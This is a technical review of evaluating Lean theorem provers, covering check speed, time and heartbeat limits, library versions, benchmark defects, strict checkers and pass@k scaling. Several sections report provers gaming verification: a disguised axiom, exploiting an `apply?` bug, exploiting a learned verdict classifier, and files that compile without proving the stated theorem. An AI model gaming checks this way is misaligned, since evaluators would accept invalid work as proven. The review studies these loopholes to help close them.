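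AXLE, a cloud service from Axiom Math, also keeps Mathlib loaded but runs each request in its own isolated process. In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) compared the service with Kimina Lean Server and with starting Lean afresh. They checked 5,000 competition-style proofs on an 8-core machine, with eight requests at a time and a limit of 150 seconds per request.

| System | Median time | 90th percentile | Checks per second |
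|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh Lean process | 5.14 s | 9.81 s | 1.03 |
| Kimina Lean Server | 0.75 s | 6.38 s | 2.13 |
| AXLE | 1.05 s | 5.96 s | 2.09 |

Kimina's median check time is about a seventh of fresh Lean's, yet its throughput is only twice as high. With eight requests always in progress and 2.13 checks finishing per second, the average check takes 3.8 seconds, five times the median. A minority of slow proofs takes up most of the time, and keeping Mathlib in memory saves only about four seconds on each.

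All three systems gave the same result for every proof, with 4,708 passing, 287 failing and 5 timing out. Caching therefore affected the computing resources this test used but not its results. The proofs came from a published collection in which most were known to compile, so they were probably easier to check than a prover's unfiltered output.

A harness can save more time when the theorem comes late in a long file. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeanProbe, a tool that checks everything above the target theorem once, saves the resulting environment, and tests each candidate against it. In one set of examples about binary heaps, a data structure, this preparation took 1.81 seconds on Linux, and each candidate then took 0.054 seconds. Checking the full file took 1.89 seconds every time. Ten candidates for one theorem would therefore take 2.3 seconds with LeanProbe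 and 18.9 seconds without it. LeanProbe suits repair loops, which test many versions of the same proof.

Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, used the same idea in a system that shortens existing Lean proofs. The system's median check took 5.7 seconds. Compiling the whole file in a fresh container took about four and a half minutes in the case they timed, including container startup.

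### Wall-clock limits and heartbeats

A wall-clock limit stops a check after a fixed number of seconds. Lean also has its own limit, measured in heartbeats. A heartbeat is 1,000 small memory allocations, and the `maxHeartbeats` option limits each declaration to 200,000 heartbeats by default. Lean counts single allocations internally, so according to its documentation, users need to divide that count by 1,000 before comparing it with `maxHeartbeats`.

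Heartbeats measure work instead of time, so the count should be about the same on a busy machine as on an idle one. Rao and colleagues relied on this when they measured up to four candidates at once in the same process. Lean keeps a separate count for each thread, and the measurements did not interfere. Rao and colleagues also switched off asynchronous elaboration, which would have let Lean do some of the work on threads outside the count.

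The default limit of 200,000 heartbeats is low enough to affect whether a proof passes. Rao and colleagues started from ten existing proofs of PutnamBench problems, and four of them exceeded that limit. One used 3.2 million heartbeats, while their shortened proof of the same theorem used under 12,000. A heartbeat limit can therefore reject a correct but inefficient proof even when a shorter proof of the same theorem would pass.

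A heartbeat limit cannot fully replace a time limit, because a computation that runs for a long time without allocating memory barely adds to the count. The limit is also usually set in the candidate file, where the model could change it unless the harness prevents this. The setting does not always work as users expect, either. In *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, a post on the Lean community's forum, Robert (2025) described an error at 200,000 heartbeats although the limit was set to one million on the command line and one billion in the file.

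The behavior also depends on the version of Lean. The command `try` runs a tactic and carries on if it fails. According to the release notes in Lean's reference manual, `try` could previously suppress the error raised when the simplification tactic `simp` ran out of heartbeats, letting the proof continue, but it no longer does so. The same proof under the same limit may therefore pass in one version and fail in another.

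### How a busy machine can reject a valid proof

Xin and colleagues repeated AXLE's speed test with different numbers of simultaneous requests on the same eight cores. Going from one request to eight raised throughput from 0.29 to 2.09 checks per second and left the median time per request at about one second. With sixteen requests, throughput stayed at 2.09, but the median rose to 4.68 seconds and the average doubled from 3.8 to 7.7 seconds, because the requests were competing for the same cores.

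Suppose a valid proof takes 90 seconds to check on its own core and the limit is 150 seconds. If the check shares the core equally with another, it takes 180 seconds and times out, so the evaluation records a failure for a valid proof. A heartbeat limit would have produced the same result in both cases.

This did not happen in AXLE's test, where the numbers of passes, failures and timeouts were the same at every load. Nearly all the proofs finished in far less than 150 seconds, which left plenty of room for delay. A tighter limit would leave less. The slowest tenth of requests took at least 6.0 seconds with eight requests at a time and at least 11.4 seconds with sixteen.

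Some evaluators therefore try again after a timeout. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) allowed a second attempt when they compared their checking system with Kimina's. A retry can pass a proof that timed out only because the machine was heavily loaded. It doesn't help candidates that always exceed the limit, and it doubles the time spent on them.

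Retrying after a crash is easier to justify, because Lean has not yet accepted or rejected the proof. AXLE automatically repeats requests after a worker crash or a network error. Harmonic rents cheap machines that the cloud provider can withdraw at any time, and when one is withdrawn, its unfinished requests go to other machines. If a harness counted these failures as rejected proofs, the pass rate would fall for reasons unrelated to the model.

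### The limits in published work

Time limits vary by a factor of almost 200. The longest is 40 minutes, in *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025). That limit covers search as well as the final check, because the system writes a proof outline and then searches inside Lean for the missing steps. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) switches off Lean's heartbeat limit by setting `maxHeartbeats` to 0 in the prover's standard header.

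| Work | What the limit applies to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Milikic and colleagues | training, short setting | 13 s per proof |
| Milikic and colleagues | training, standard setting | 60 s per proof |
| Dos Santos and colleagues | example code for Kimina Lean Server | 120 s |
| Xin and colleagues | AXLE's speed test | 150 s per request |
| Milikic and colleagues | collecting verdicts on provers' output | 180 s per command and 800,000 heartbeats |
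| Cao and colleagues | proof search and checking | 2,400 s |
| Davis | standard file header | no heartbeat limit |

The same time limit can also leave different amounts of time for the proof. If a harness starts a fresh process and counts the Mathlib import towards the limit, a 13-second limit leaves about nine seconds for the proof on hardware like that in AXLE's test. If Mathlib is already loaded, the proof gets all 13 seconds.

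Milikic and colleagues measured how many valid proofs a short time limit rejects. Of 24,576 candidates that their prover wrote during training, 870 timed out at 60 seconds. They rechecked these with a limit of 600 seconds each and got a verdict on 797. In total, 463 proofs, more than half of those that had timed out, were valid. Accepting them would raise the share of accepted candidates from 61.1% to 63.0%.

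The effect on pass@32 would probably be smaller, because a slow proof adds a theorem to the score only if none of the other 31 candidates passed. It could still matter for the hardest theorems, which have few accepted proofs and may need longer ones. Some of the 870 may also have timed out because 64 checks were running at once, and the recheck does not distinguish these from proofs that are slow to check on their own.

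Time limits during training affect the model itself, because a valid proof that times out earns no reward. Milikic and colleagues trained the same prover with limits of 60 and 13 seconds, then tested both versions on all 488 miniF2F problems with 180 seconds per proof. The version trained with the 60-second limit reached 62.4% at pass@1 and 71.3% at pass@32, compared with 59.8% and 69.7% for the 13-second version. Each version was trained only once, and the gap at pass@32 is not much larger than the variation between repeated tests.

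### The cost of a full evaluation

On miniF2F's 244 test problems, 32 chains with two repair rounds need up to 244 × 32 × 3 = 23,424 checks. At the rates in AXLE's test, one 8-core machine would take 6.3 hours with fresh Lean processes (1.03 checks per second) and 3.1 hours with Kimina Lean Server (2.13 per second). Plain sampling with 8,192 samples per theorem needs about two million checks, which would take the same machine 22 days with fresh processes and 11 days with the server.

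These are upper limits, since a harness may stop at the first accepted proof. But the checks themselves may be slower. Milikic and colleagues checked the output of three recent provers with 64 parallel workers that kept Mathlib loaded, and completed only 0.83 checks per second. At that rate the 23,424 checks would take 7.8 hours, even on a much larger machine. The same software checked more than five proofs per second on a collection of finished proofs, although on different hardware. Provers' raw output seems to take considerably longer to check than published proofs.

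Adding workers has limited value when a few slow checks hold up a batch. Milikic and colleagues gained 15% in throughput by going from 32 workers to 64, and less than 1% by going from 64 to 96.

How much checking speed matters depends on the prover. A model that writes up to 30,000 tokens before each check will probably spend longer writing than waiting for Lean. Logical Intelligence's prover called Lean about 1.7 million times over the 672 PutnamBench problems. Those calls would take about nine days on the 8-core machine at 2.13 checks per second.

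### State left over from earlier requests

A process that handles many requests may carry state over from one to the next, such as a lemma an earlier candidate defined, an option it changed or a rule it added to `simp`. Lean may then accept a later candidate that would fail on its own, or reject a valid one because it reuses a name. A candidate that crashes the process or exhausts its memory can also disrupt other requests.

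AXLE's isolated processes prevent this leakage, but they add 0.3 seconds to the median time and reduce throughput by about 2% compared with Kimina. Rao and colleagues keep one process but discard whatever a candidate adds to the environment. LeanProbe updates its saved environment only after Lean accepts a complete declaration. Kimina Lean Server reuses its processes, but its verdicts matched those of fresh Lean on all 5,000 proofs in AXLE's test, so any leakage there did not affect them. However, those were mostly ordinary, working proofs, and a model in training may produce much stranger files.

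A harness can also use a warm process for speed, then recheck the winning proof in a fresh one. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a prover that uses Kimina Lean Server during search but always verifies the finished file afresh. The second check adds little time because only accepted proofs need it. For miniF2F, that means at most 244 extra checks, or about four minutes on the 8-core machine. Rechecking catches proofs that passed only because of leftover state, but it does not recover valid proofs that the warm process rejected. AXLE also offers tests stricter than compilation, which are needed to catch other kinds of wrongly accepted proof.

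### Predicting Lean's verdict

Milikic and colleagues tried to avoid some checks by training language models to predict their results. They trained the models on 4.84 million Lean programs with known verdicts and tested them on 68,932 candidates from three provers. Lean had accepted 40.8% of the candidates, so a predictor that rejected everything would be right 59.2% of the time.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Candidates per second on one GPU |
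|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, 395 million parameters | 58.6% | 264 |
| Larger classifier, 8 billion parameters | 75.2% | 4.9 |
| Model that predicts Lean's messages, 4 billion parameters | 85.1% | 3.3 |
| Larger classifier followed by the message model | 87.8% | 3.5 |

The combined predictor accepts a candidate only if both of its models do. It was about four times as fast as the 64 Lean workers on the same kind of material, and it accepted 97.4% of the valid proofs. That rate and its overall accuracy imply that it also accepted about 19% of the invalid ones.

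That error rate rules the predictor out for scoring a benchmark, because each additional sample gives it another chance to accept an invalid proof. Even if a predictor wrongly accepted only 1% of invalid proofs, and its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of 32 invalid candidates 27.5% of the time. Its predicted messages are also a poor substitute for real diagnostics in a repair loop, since the message model accepted 260 programs in a sample of 1,002 invalid ones.

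Training tolerates errors better. Milikic and colleagues ran Lean alongside the combined predictor, kept the verdicts Lean had finished after about 90 seconds, and used predictions for the remaining 57% or so. Each training step became 31% shorter, and the resulting prover scored 62.2% at pass@1, almost the same as with Lean alone. However, the predictor became less reliable as the prover changed. Its false acceptance rate rose from 17.8% early in training to 28.9% at step 250. When the small classifier was used instead, the rate reached 99.6%, which suggests that the prover had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

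Predictions can also determine which candidates Lean checks first. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, only 9% of the candidates were valid. Milikic and colleagues took the groups of candidates that contained at least one valid proof and allowed one Lean check per group. The predictor's choice was valid in 57.2% of these groups, compared with 47.9% for a random choice. With eight checks per group, the advantage shrank to about two percentage points.

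## Library versions and proofs that are wrongly accepted or rejected

Whether Lean accepts a proof also depends on the versions of Lean and Mathlib the evaluator installed. An update can make a correct proof fail or stop a problem from compiling. Gaps in the checker can let an invalid proof pass. Two pass rates are therefore comparable only if both evaluations used much the same standard for accepting proofs.

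### Problems that no longer compile

Li and Li checked proofs with Lean 4.29 and a 2026 version of Mathlib. Thirty of their 167 miniF2F problems use an older notation for sums or products, `∑ x in s`, which this Mathlib cannot parse; current versions use `∑ x ∈ s`. The harness takes each statement from the benchmark and adds only the model's proof, so no proof could avoid the error, and all 6,360 attempts on these problems failed.

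To select difficult problems, Li and Li kept only those with a low success rate in an initial screening. The thirty problems passed this filter because a problem that cannot compile has a success rate of zero. Any set of problems chosen for difficulty can include broken ones for the same reason.

The problems that do not compile lowered absolute scores considerably. With fresh retries, Qwen solved 45 problems, which is 26.9% of all 167 but 32.8% of the 137 that compile. Comparisons between prompts were less affected, because every prompt failed on the same 30 problems. Excluding these made the differences between prompts about a fifth larger and changed none of the conclusions.

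Renamed theorems cause a less visible problem. Li and Li also tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which its developers had evaluated with Lean 4.9 and a version of Mathlib from August 2024. Of the unknown names in its failed attempts, 93% were valid in that older library and have since changed. These attempts might still have failed with the older version, because they may have contained other mistakes. The outdated names may help explain why error messages did little for this model, since a message that a name is unknown does not supply the new one.

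General-purpose models can be even further out of date. Of the 167 failed Qwen proofs that Li and Li tried to repair, 50 were written in Lean 3, the previous major version, whose syntax Lean 4 rejects.

### What pinning a toolchain fixes

Evaluators can pin the toolchain, which means using the same versions of Lean and Mathlib in every run. Statements then still compile, names stay valid, and tactics behave as before. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) note in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that a benchmark can stop compiling within months of its release, and they ask publishers to state the version it was written for.

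A pinned version favors models trained on code from the same period. Lean 4.9 suits DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but a newer model's proofs may use theorems or tactics that Lean 4.9 lacks. Running each model on the version that suits it removes this disadvantage, but a newer Mathlib may then give some models a lemma that makes a problem easy. Running every model on both the older and newer versions and reporting both scores would be more informative. AXLE makes this fairly practical because it offers several versions of Lean and Mathlib through one service.

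Even then, someone has to port the statements, and this can change how hard they are to prove. When ProofNet first appeared, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set, so one of its theorems described the set as closed and equal to its set of cluster points. A later version, ProofNet#, uses Mathlib's newer definition `Perfect`, which comes with many ready-made lemmas. In Lean, a proof about one description does not apply to the other until someone proves them equivalent, even though mathematicians use the two interchangeably.

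An old version can also exclude problems. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, dropped nine of the 658 PutnamBench problems because they were incompatible with Lean 4.9, but still reported scores out of 658, which had a negligible effect. They also removed 23 of the 100 combinatorics problems in CombiBench, because these were incompatible or had more than one placeholder. They solved 12 of the remaining 77, or 15.6%, but reported the score as 12 out of 100.

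### Corrected benchmarks are different benchmarks

Each round of corrections to a benchmark creates another version. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used variants of miniF2F, not counting miniF2F-v2, and observe that papers often don't specify which one. Ren and colleagues started from the version with Kimina's corrections and changed one more test problem and two validation problems.

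Ammanamanchi and colleagues also ran automated checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, looking for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and common traps, such as Lean's conventions that 2/0 = 0 and that 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers. An early Lean 4 version of miniF2F had 13 defects that the checks could prove, a later release of the same version had 6, and a version from Harmonic with 485 problems had none. Such checks cannot detect statements that don't match the English problem, so the real number of errors is probably higher.

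One PutnamBench theorem is false because its Lean version is missing a pair of parentheses. The original problem is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational if f is a power series whose coefficients are all 0 or 1 and f(2/3) = 3/2. The Lean version has `f 1/2` instead of `f (1/2)`, and Lean reads this as f(1)/2. No finite sum of distinct powers of 2/3 equals 3/2, so infinitely many coefficients must be 1, and the series for f(1) diverges. Lean gives a divergent sum the value 0, so a proof of the formal theorem would have to show that 0 is irrational.

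*Maestro* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents that proved 22 benchmark statements false, including two in PutnamBench and two in arXivLean. The arXivLean maintainers later removed their two, so scores on the earlier and later releases have different denominators. Similarly, PutnamBench scores from before August 2026 predate the 28 corrections that resulted from Logical Intelligence's run.

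Correcting faulty statements can raise or lower a score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with proven defects from four datasets and corrected them by hand. The provers DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the faulty versions, but solved three and two of the corrected ones, respectively. However, many faulty statements are too weak rather than false, for instance because they leave out half of the question, and correcting those makes the benchmark harder. The provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested scored lower on ProofNet# than on the original ProofNet. The two effects can cancel out, so similar scores on two versions do not mean that the versions are equally difficult.

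### How an invalid proof can pass

A file can compile without proving the intended theorem. The simplest case is a proof that contains `sorry`. A file may also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and derive the theorem from it. It may also change the theorem by stating something weaker or by redefining a symbol so that the same text has a different meaning. In an example from Xin and colleagues, a file redefines the square root and then "proves" that the square root of 4 is 4.

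Some tactics also require trusting more than Lean's kernel. `native_decide` proves a claim by running compiled code, so the result depends on Lean's whole compiler. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend banning or restricting it because known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

Sometimes the benchmark itself creates a loophole, because the model can cite an axiom in the problem file or an earlier theorem there that ends in `sorry`. The automated checks flagged 199 cases of this kind in ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems that Ren and colleagues released with their model.

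The best protection against altered statements is to keep the model from writing them. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for applied mathematics, uses a repair prompt that requests only the body of the proof, which the harness inserts into a fixed template. The prompt also prohibits `sorry`, axioms and several search tactics, but the model may not follow these instructions.

Li and Li also use a fixed statement, and they searched the text of all 7,217 accepted proofs for suspicious constructs. They found only one `sorry`, in a part of a proof that didn't affect the result. A text search is a reasonable way to catch careless mistakes, but it can miss a deliberate trick. Xin and colleagues cite a case from another benchmark in which a coding agent disguised an axiom so that the word "axiom" never appeared in the file. Using Lean to list the axioms the finished theorem depends on would have exposed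 it.

### Two bugs and the scores they affected

`apply?` searches Mathlib for theorems that might apply to the current goal, and the person writing the proof is meant to replace it with one of its suggestions. *LeanTree* (2025) explains that leaving it in a finished proof is equivalent to using `sorry`. Lean normally gives the same warning for both, but before version 4.20 a bug could suppress the warning for `apply?`, and a harness would then count the proof as complete.

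Ammanamanchi and colleagues report at least three affected proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. One of the Putnam problems concerns an n × n matrix of 1s and −1s with orthogonal rows. The task is to show that if some a × b submatrix contains only 1s, then ab ≤ n. The model's proof restates both sides in terms of cardinal numbers and then uses `apply?` for the inequality itself, which is what it had to prove.

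Ren and colleagues had described this use of cardinal numbers as a skill that their 7-billion-parameter model discovered through reinforcement learning. The model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had not, raising the combined total from 49 to 62. *LeanTree* suggests instead that the smaller model may have learned to exploit `apply?`. This is plausible because training rewarded every proof that Lean accepted, even incomplete ones.

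The headline scores changed little. In *Prover Agent*, Baba, Liu and colleagues (2026) quote results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that they say were obtained with the bug fixed. The larger model's PutnamBench total is 47 instead of 49, and its best miniF2F score is still 88.9%. The claim about the smaller model's new skill was weakened more, because two of the published examples were invalid.

Pinning the Lean version can preserve such a bug. An evaluator who chooses Lean 4.9 to be fair to an older model also gets the faulty behavior of `apply?` and has to ban the tactic separately.

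Baba and colleagues also knew of a bug in the REPL, the program that keeps Lean running between checks, that could let invalid proofs pass, so they checked proofs with `lake build`, Lean's ordinary build command, and made sure none used `apply?`. They also reran their baseline, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which is Lin and colleagues' smaller model. In their run, it proved 83.3% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 samples, whereas Lin and colleagues had reported 84.6% with 32.

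The gap of 1.3 points is about three problems, and could come from the REPL bug, the luck of sampling or a different version of miniF2F. The gap still affects the comparison Baba and colleagues wanted to make. With the same prover, 50 samples and no repair, their system reached 84.4%, which is above the rerun baseline but slightly below the published one.

### What strict checkers add

A strict checker compares the candidate with a separate file that contains the official statement. AXLE's `verify_proof` rejects a candidate if its theorem does not match that statement, if it contains `sorry`, if it depends on any axiom beyond three standard ones, or if it uses code marked as unsafe. It does not check that everything in the file went through the kernel in the normal way, and someone who knows Lean well can write a file where this is not the case. Two slower tools, SafeVerify and Comparator,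 guard against this by sending the file's declarations through the kernel again.

Xin and colleagues, who built AXLE, compared the three on 1,000 requests from the service's traffic. They used a 16-core machine and ran four requests at a time, with a 600-second limit per request.

| Checker | Median time | Time for all 1,000 requests | Requests with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 38 minutes | 1,000 |
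| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 2.6 hours | 999 |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 10.5 hours | 938 |

Comparator ran out of time on 62 requests and agreed with `verify_proof` on the other 938, where both tools rejected 880 proofs and accepted 58. Only the 58 accepted proofs can show whether `verify_proof` accepts invalid proofs, and finding no errors among them is still compatible with an error rate of about 5%. The requests also came from ordinary users, who had little reason to attack the checker.

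SafeVerify disagreed with `verify_proof` on seven requests, each time rejecting a proof that both other tools accepted. The cause was how Lean names helper definitions marked as private. It gives each one an internal name that includes the name of its module, roughly the file it belongs to. The official statement and the candidate were separate modules, so the same helper had a different internal name in each. SafeVerify looked for the name from the official statement in the candidate, did not find it, and rejected the submission, although the theorem itself matched.

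These seven rejections were wrong, and they make up 12% of the 58 proofs that the other two tools accepted. A benchmark whose official files contain no private definitions should not have this problem. In general, however, a stricter checker can lower a pass rate for reasons unrelated to whether the proofs are valid.

### A fast check in the loop and a strict one at the end

At the rates in this test, checking every candidate in a full miniF2F run with repair (23,424 checks) would take about 15 hours with `verify_proof` and more than ten days with Comparator, the strictest checker. Running Comparator only on the final proof of each theorem would take at most 2.6 hours. Benchmark proofs may be quicker to check than the proofs in AXLE's traffic, but the proportions should be similar.

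The strict check therefore belongs at the end, alongside the recheck in a fresh Lean process. If the strict checker rejects the final proof, the harness stopped too early and should resume sampling with the remaining budget. The strict check should have a generous time limit, since a timeout does not show that a proof is invalid.

Training needs more care, because every accepted candidate earns a reward. A strict check at the end comes too late to stop the model from learning to exploit a loophole. The fast check itself has to catch placeholders, added axioms and altered statements. `verify_proof` does this with little more computation than compiling the file takes.

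Lean Eval, a benchmark from the developers of Lean, keeps the official statement and the submitted proof in separate files. For each problem, it supplies `Challenge.lean`, which contains the statement; `Solution.lean`, which connects that statement to the submitted theorem; and two configuration files. Solvers write their proofs in `Submission.lean` and can add files of helper lemmas. They may use any fast checker while searching, but a problem counts as solved only if Comparator accepts the submission. Comparator requires the proof to pass both Lean's own checker and a second one called NanoDa, so a bug in one of them is not enough to let a false theorem through.

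Lean Eval supports two versions of Lean, each with its own pinned Mathlib, and stores the version and the exact state of the benchmark with every result. Each statement has a revision number. Automated tests check that all statements compile on both versions, which would have caught the thirty miniF2F problems that Li and Li could not use. The tests do not compare what the statements mean on each version, so if Mathlib changes a definition, the same text could still state a different theorem.

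## How scores rise with more samples

In 2025, several prover teams each published one model's scores at different budgets, up to 8,192 samples per theorem. Newer systems have since surpassed these scores. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) described a ByteDance system that proved all but one of miniF2F's 244 test problems, and Logical Intelligence's prover completed PutnamBench in August 2026. The older scores are still useful because each set keeps the model fixed and changes only the number of samples, without any repair.

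### miniF2F at up to 8,192 samples

The table gives pass@k on the miniF2F test problems. The Goedel figures come from Lin and colleagues. The others come from Ren and colleagues, who took the Kimina scores from Kimina's developers. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 32 | k = 1,024 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | – | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
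| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | – | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-72B | 52.9% | 68.9% | 77.9% | 80.7% |

The Goedel and DeepSeek tests both used Lean 4.9 and nearly identical versions of the test set, so those four rows are reasonably comparable.

Most of the benefit of extra samples comes early. For the larger DeepSeek model, each doubling from 1 to 32 samples adds 4.1 percentage points on average, and each later doubling adds about 0.8. Because gains have to shrink as a score nears 100%, the failure rate is also useful. It falls from 17.6% at 32 samples to 13.4% at 1,024 and 11.1% at 8,192, a relative reduction of 5 or 6% per doubling. If that pace continued, halving the remaining failures would take about 11 more doublings, to about 17 million samples per theorem.

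Gains do not always shrink steadily. Lin and colleagues published scores for every doubling from 32 to 8,192 samples. Their 32B model gained 1.7 points from the first doubling, about 0.6 from each of the next three, and 0.2 or less from each of the rest. The 8B model gained 1.5 points from the first doubling and then about half a point from each one until the last two, which added 0.8 and 0.9. Each of those last two gains amounts to only about two more problems solved, so the late rise may be luck.

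At 8,192 samples, the larger DeepSeek model still failed on 27 problems. Ten came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, ten from the much easier AMC contests, and two from the 130 problems taken from the MATH collection. Chen, Gu and colleagues also found that some AMC problems were among the hardest their system solved. These problems are fairly simple to reason about in words but awkward to prove in Lean, for instance because the proof has to count the roots of an equation.

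A smaller model with more samples can overtake a larger one with fewer. Goedel's 8B model needs between 1,024 and 2,048 samples to match the 88.1% that the 32B model reaches with 32. If both models write proofs of similar length, each sample from the 8B model takes about a quarter of the computation, so matching the larger model takes 8 to 16 times as much computation in total. DeepSeek's 7B model reaches 82.0% with 8,192 samples, about one problem short of the score DeepSeek's larger model reaches with 32.

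Better training has raised pass rates more than larger models or more samples have. The 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) reached 60.2% with 102,400 samples per theorem. Its successor of the same size came within two points of that with a single sample, although it was tested on a corrected version of the benchmark.

Leads measured at 32 samples often narrow at larger budgets. Goedel's 32B model leads Kimina's 72B model by about 19 points at 32 samples and 11 at 8,192. Its lead over Goedel's 8B model grows from 3.5 points at 32 samples to 4.2 at 512, then falls to 2.0 at 8,192. But the gap between the two DeepSeek models barely changes, from 6.8 points at 32 samples to 6.9 at 8,192. Ren and colleagues correctly wrote that this gap widens considerably between 1 and 8,192 samples, but nearly all of the widening happens by 32. Pass@32 scores alone therefore don't show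 how large a lead will be at 8,192 samples.

### PutnamBench, where most problems stay unsolved

Ren and colleagues tested their models on PutnamBench with and without reasoning, which here means a plain-language argument that the model writes before the formal proof. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | k = 32 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671B with reasoning | 22 | 33 | 49 |
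| 671B without reasoning | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| 7B with reasoning | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 7B without reasoning | 11 | 15 | 23 |

Fixing the `apply?` bug lowers the 49 to 47. From 32 to 1,024 samples, the larger model with reasoning solved about five more problems with each doubling, with little sign of levelling off. The pattern is similar on *FormalMATH* (2025), another benchmark with low scores. A step-by-step prover based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 4.9% of its problems with one search per problem, 10.3% with four and 17.4% with 32, a gain of about 2.5 percentage points per doubling throughout.

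Steady gains do not mean that sampling would eventually solve the whole benchmark. If every PutnamBench problem had the same tiny probability of success, 32 times as many samples would solve nearly 32 times as many problems. In fact, the number solved roughly doubled, so the model must have had almost no chance of solving most of the problems, even with the extra samples.

Goedel's 32B model solved 43 problems with 32 samples, almost as many as DeepSeek's 671B model with 1,024. At 32 samples each, it solved about twice as many as the DeepSeek model, whereas on miniF2F the two were less than six points apart. (The two tests used slightly different releases of PutnamBench.)

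The last row of the table needs more caution. The 7B model solved more than twice as many problems without reasoning as with it, but it may have learned to exploit `apply?` when running without reasoning. If one sample in a thousand triggers a bug, the chance of triggering it at least once is about 3% with 32 samples and about 64% with 1,024, so the bug can distort pass@1,024 while barely affecting pass@32.

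### How training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@32

In reinforcement learning, a prover generates several attempted proofs of each training theorem, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. An approach that works on many theorems becomes more common, which leaves less probability for unusual ones. This raises the average success rate but lowers it on theorems that only an unusual approach can prove.

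Suppose a model proves one theorem with probability 30% per attempt and another with probability 5%, and that training changes these to 80% and 1%. Average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 40.5%, but average pass@32 falls from 90.3% to 63.8%. The model was already almost certain to prove the first theorem within 32 attempts, and it is now much less likely to prove the second.

Lin and colleagues saw this happen in the later stages of training Goedel-Prover-V2, both in reinforcement learning and in the earlier stage when the model learned from examples of correct proofs. Pass@1 went up while pass@32 went down. They responded by averaging the weights, the numbers that make up the model:

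```
final weights = (1 − α) · base weights + α · trained weights
```

Here α is between 0 and 1. The idea is that the base model still has some of the variety that training removed. Lin and colleagues averaged once after training on examples, started reinforcement learning from the result, and averaged again at the end.

The researchers mixed the base model with versions of the trained model saved at three points in reinforcement learning, and tested four values of α, the trained model's share, from 0.6 to 0.9. (The paper also calls α the weight of the base model, which contradicts its formula.) As α increased, pass@1 rose, but pass@32 rose and then fell. The best mixture therefore depends on the number of attempts, so a developer who plans to report pass@32 has a reason to release a different model than a developer who cares about single attempts.

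*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* reports that reinforcement learning raised its model's pass@k at all six budgets tested, by 1.8 points at 32 samples and 2.8 at 102,400. The effect may depend on the length of training, since Lin and colleagues saw pass@k decline only in later stages.

In *EconProver*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how repetitive the samples from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B are by counting the distinct three-token sequences across the first 20 tokens of its proofs. They found that these opening tokens largely determine the rest of a proof. Both this count and the pass rate rose quickly at first and then more slowly. This similarity is weak evidence that repetition causes the slowdown in the pass rate, because both quantities have to rise with the number of samples, and a pass rate also flattens when only hard theorems remain.

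In a more informative experiment, Li and colleagues trained eight prefixes (short learned inputs that steer the model), each on a set of problems weighted towards one level of difficulty, and divided the samples equally among them. With reasoning switched off, pass@16 rose from 65.6% to 70.5%, and eight samples covered 84.1% of the sequences found in 512 samples, up from 74.3%. However, prefixes trained on randomly grouped problems raised pass@16 to 68.9% while coverage hardly changed. About two thirds of the gain in pass@16 therefore seems to have come from something other than the measured variety, perhaps the additional training. With reasoning switched on, the specialized prefixes raised pass@16 by 2.0 points but pass@32 by only 0.4.

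Other ways of adding variety have also brought small gains. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 reached 60.2% when all 102,400 samples used a prompt that asked for reasoning, and 60.7% when only half did. In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a prover with 1.7 billion parameters that solved 79.9% of miniF2F. The versions saved during its training together solved 81.1%, or three more problems, but they also had more attempts in total.

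### Why equal k is not equal cost

Two models with the same k can use very different amounts of computation. Li and colleagues measured the provers' average output length on miniF2F and reran the tests, so the scores below differ slightly from those above. EconProver-GD is their modified version of Goedel's 8B model.

| Prover | Samples | Tokens per sample | Tokens per theorem | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
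| DeepSeek 7B without reasoning | 32 | 443 | 14,000 | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B with reasoning | 32 | 4,500 | 144,000 | 75.8% |
| Goedel 8B without reasoning | 32 | 500 | 16,000 | 75.8% |
| Goedel 8B with reasoning | 32 | 12,300 | 394,000 | 84.4% |
| EconProver-GD | 16 | 2,900 | 46,000 | 84.0% |

The first four rows are all pass@32, but the fourth uses 28 times as many tokens as the first. With reasoning, Goedel's model writes 2.7 times as many tokens as DeepSeek's. With the same number of tokens as Goedel's, DeepSeek's model could generate about 88 samples instead of 32, which would add only about a point according to its published curve. Most of Goedel's lead would therefore remain if both models used the same number of tokens.

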